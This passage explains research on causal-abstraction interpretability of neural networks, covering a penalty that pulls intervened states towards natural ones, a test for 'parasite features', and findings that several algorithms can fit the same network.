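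To reduce such shifts, the researchers train the alignment with a penalty that pulls each state towards the average of natural states that have the values the intervention is meant to produce. In a simulated task with ten classes, training with this penalty alone reduced the distance to natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% either way. These alignments also worked better on unfamiliar classes. Across these experiments, the distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on such classes. The researchers warn that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not remove it.

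A test for parasite features has to compare the state after an intervention with natural states that have the intended value of the variable. Being close to some natural state is not enough, because pushing "the woman" towards a plural verb may produce a state that the network normally reaches with plural subjects. In the toy network, copying the carry into 18 + 11 gives S = 2.5, but real problems with a carry have S between −0.4 and 0.4, so this comparison reveals the feature.

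### Several algorithms for one network

Even without a spurious link, a network may fit more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could fit the same network, and that one algorithm could fit different subspaces of it. They conclude that the field's criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation.

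Wu and colleagues accept this for causal abstraction. The toy network with hidden values (x, 0, x) has two correct descriptions, one with x in the third neuron and one with x along the rotated direction. Aligning more of the hidden variables can rule out some descriptions, but Wu and colleagues expect complex networks to have several fully correct ones. Having several is not always a problem, because a detailed algorithm and a shorter one that skips some of its steps can both be correct.

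Parasite features increase the number of algorithms that fit, since any two directions that meet the separation condition provide another match. But they would be a problem even if only one alignment passed the test, because that alignment could still combine two directions that are separate in the network.
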